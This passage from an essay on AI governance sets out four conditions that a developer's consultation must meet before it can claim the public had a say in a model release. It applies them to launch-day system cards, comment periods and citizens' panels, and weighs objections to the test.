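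All of this happens in agencies that must ask for comments and that courts can overrule for ignoring an important one. A company doesn't have to invite comments on a release or consider the ones it gets. Consultation would probably change its decisions less than it changes an agency's, unless the company binds itself in advance.

### A test of meaningful input

The evidence suggests four conditions that a process should meet before a developer can say that it gave people a say in a release.

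- The developer asks before it decides, while it is still willing to choose another option.
- The people it asks have the information they need, in a form they can use.
- The developer answers their arguments and says what it did about them.
- Their input can change the outcome.

A developer that asks for public comments before the announcement may still fail to meet the first condition. If it has already signed contracts with 40 partners, comments on the choice of partners come too late, even if the launch is two months away. The draft plan should therefore list the options that are still open.

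Someone has to check the second condition with readers. A developer could ask ten people from the intended audience to read the draft and explain what might go wrong. If eight can't, the developer should rewrite the draft or pay an independent group to translate it.

The third condition applies to arguments rather than letters, so if 5,000 people send the same objection, one serious answer is enough. Three brief mentions like those the EPA gave the average campaign might not be enough, even though the agency could truthfully say it had responded.

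The last condition is the hardest for outsiders to verify. One consultation that changes nothing proves little, because the public may have agreed with the plan. A long record is more informative. If each consultation had a one in four chance of changing a release, the chance that ten in a row would change nothing is only about 6 per cent. The developer can also state beforehand which responses would change its plan. For example, it could say that it will wait three months if most hospitals say they can't install repairs sooner.

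The list deliberately omits satisfaction with the process, because people who lose will often be dissatisfied even with a good process, as the Swedish students were.

### The test applied to three processes

The developer of the flaw-finding model could try one of three processes. In the first, it publishes a clear and complete system card on launch day. In the second, it publishes a draft launch plan, takes comments for four weeks and replies to them in writing. In the third, it asks a citizens' panel to set a limit on the chance of a serious attack on hospitals and promises not to launch any model that exceeds it.

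| | Launch-day system card | Comments with written replies | Panel with a binding limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked before the decision | No | Yes, if the plan is still open | Yes |
| Informed | Specialists are; most others are not | Partly, depending on the draft | Yes, if the briefing is fair |
| Answered | No | Yes | Yes, if the developer shows how it applied the limit |
| Able to change the outcome | Not this launch, but perhaps later ones | Only if the developer is willing | Yes, on the limit |

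The system card, however good, gives the public no say in the launch it accompanies. It may still influence the next launch, and a critic who finds a serious mistake might persuade the developer to suspend a hosted model. The developer could fairly claim to have explained its decision, but not to have consulted anyone about it.

The comment period may or may not give the public a say, depending on how the developer responds. Suppose a clinic technician writes that repairs take six months, and the developer replies, "Thank you. We have considered the time needed for repairs and remain confident in our plan." That reply shows only that somebody read the comment. If the developer instead moves the launch, or provides records showing that most clinics install repairs within five weeks, it has seriously considered the technician's objection. Only moving the launch would show that comments can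 change the plan, but providing the records would at least let the technician check them and reply.

The panel gives the public the most say, but a binding limit still leaves the developer some freedom in how it estimates the risk. Suppose the panel sets the limit at 1 per cent and the developer thinks the true chance is somewhere between 0.5 and 3 per cent. The developer can settle on 0.9 per cent and launch if it may use its own best guess, but it must wait if it has to use the top of the range. The panel should therefore decide how to treat uncertainty as well as where to set the limit, and someone outside the company should check the estimate.

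A developer could let a panel set the limit, take comments on how it plans to apply the limit, and publish its final reasons at launch. For a small update to a model already on sale, publishing the reasons alone would probably be enough, because the burden of asking people could outweigh anything they might gain from it.

### Where a reasonable person could reject the test

One objection is that the public should have its say through elections, and that companies should simply obey the law. We don't expect a drug company to poll the public before it sells a drug. The Odyssean Institute quotes Johannes Himmelreich, who considers public participation in AI resource-intensive and "morally myopic" and would rather make existing government more democratic. This objection is serious, and it would be persuasive if a legislature had set limits on risk and given an agency the power to enforce them.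 No American law yet does this for frontier models in general. Even if one did, people exposed to the same model in other countries, such as Kenya, would have no vote.

Others could argue that the first condition is too strict, and that people have a say as long as they can challenge a decision and get it reversed, even if the challenge comes after the decision. That argument fails for published weights, but it has some force for a hosted model whose harms build up slowly. A patients' group that can get such a model suspended within two weeks arguably has more power than one that only sent in comments a month earlier. In those cases, the test should probably accept a quick and effective appeal in place of prior consultation.

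Emergencies need an exception too. If a developer discovers that attackers are using its model against hospitals, it should restrict the model immediately and ask people's views later. The exception should cover only restrictions, since an emergency will rarely require a developer to launch something.

A different critic might reject the fourth condition because honest reasons show respect for people whether or not they can change anything. Macuga's argument about public health supports this, but it is an argument for publishing reasons, which is consistent with the test. An honest explanation shows a patient respect without giving them any influence on the release.

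The test could also be too weak, because it doesn't specify whom the developer has to consult. A company could meet all four conditions by consulting its 40 largest customers early, informing them fully, answering every point and changing its plan to suit them. The record of American rulemaking suggests that something like this usually happens unless someone tries to prevent it. A developer that claims to have given the public a say should therefore also have to show that it consulted people who bear the risk, not only those who buy the product.
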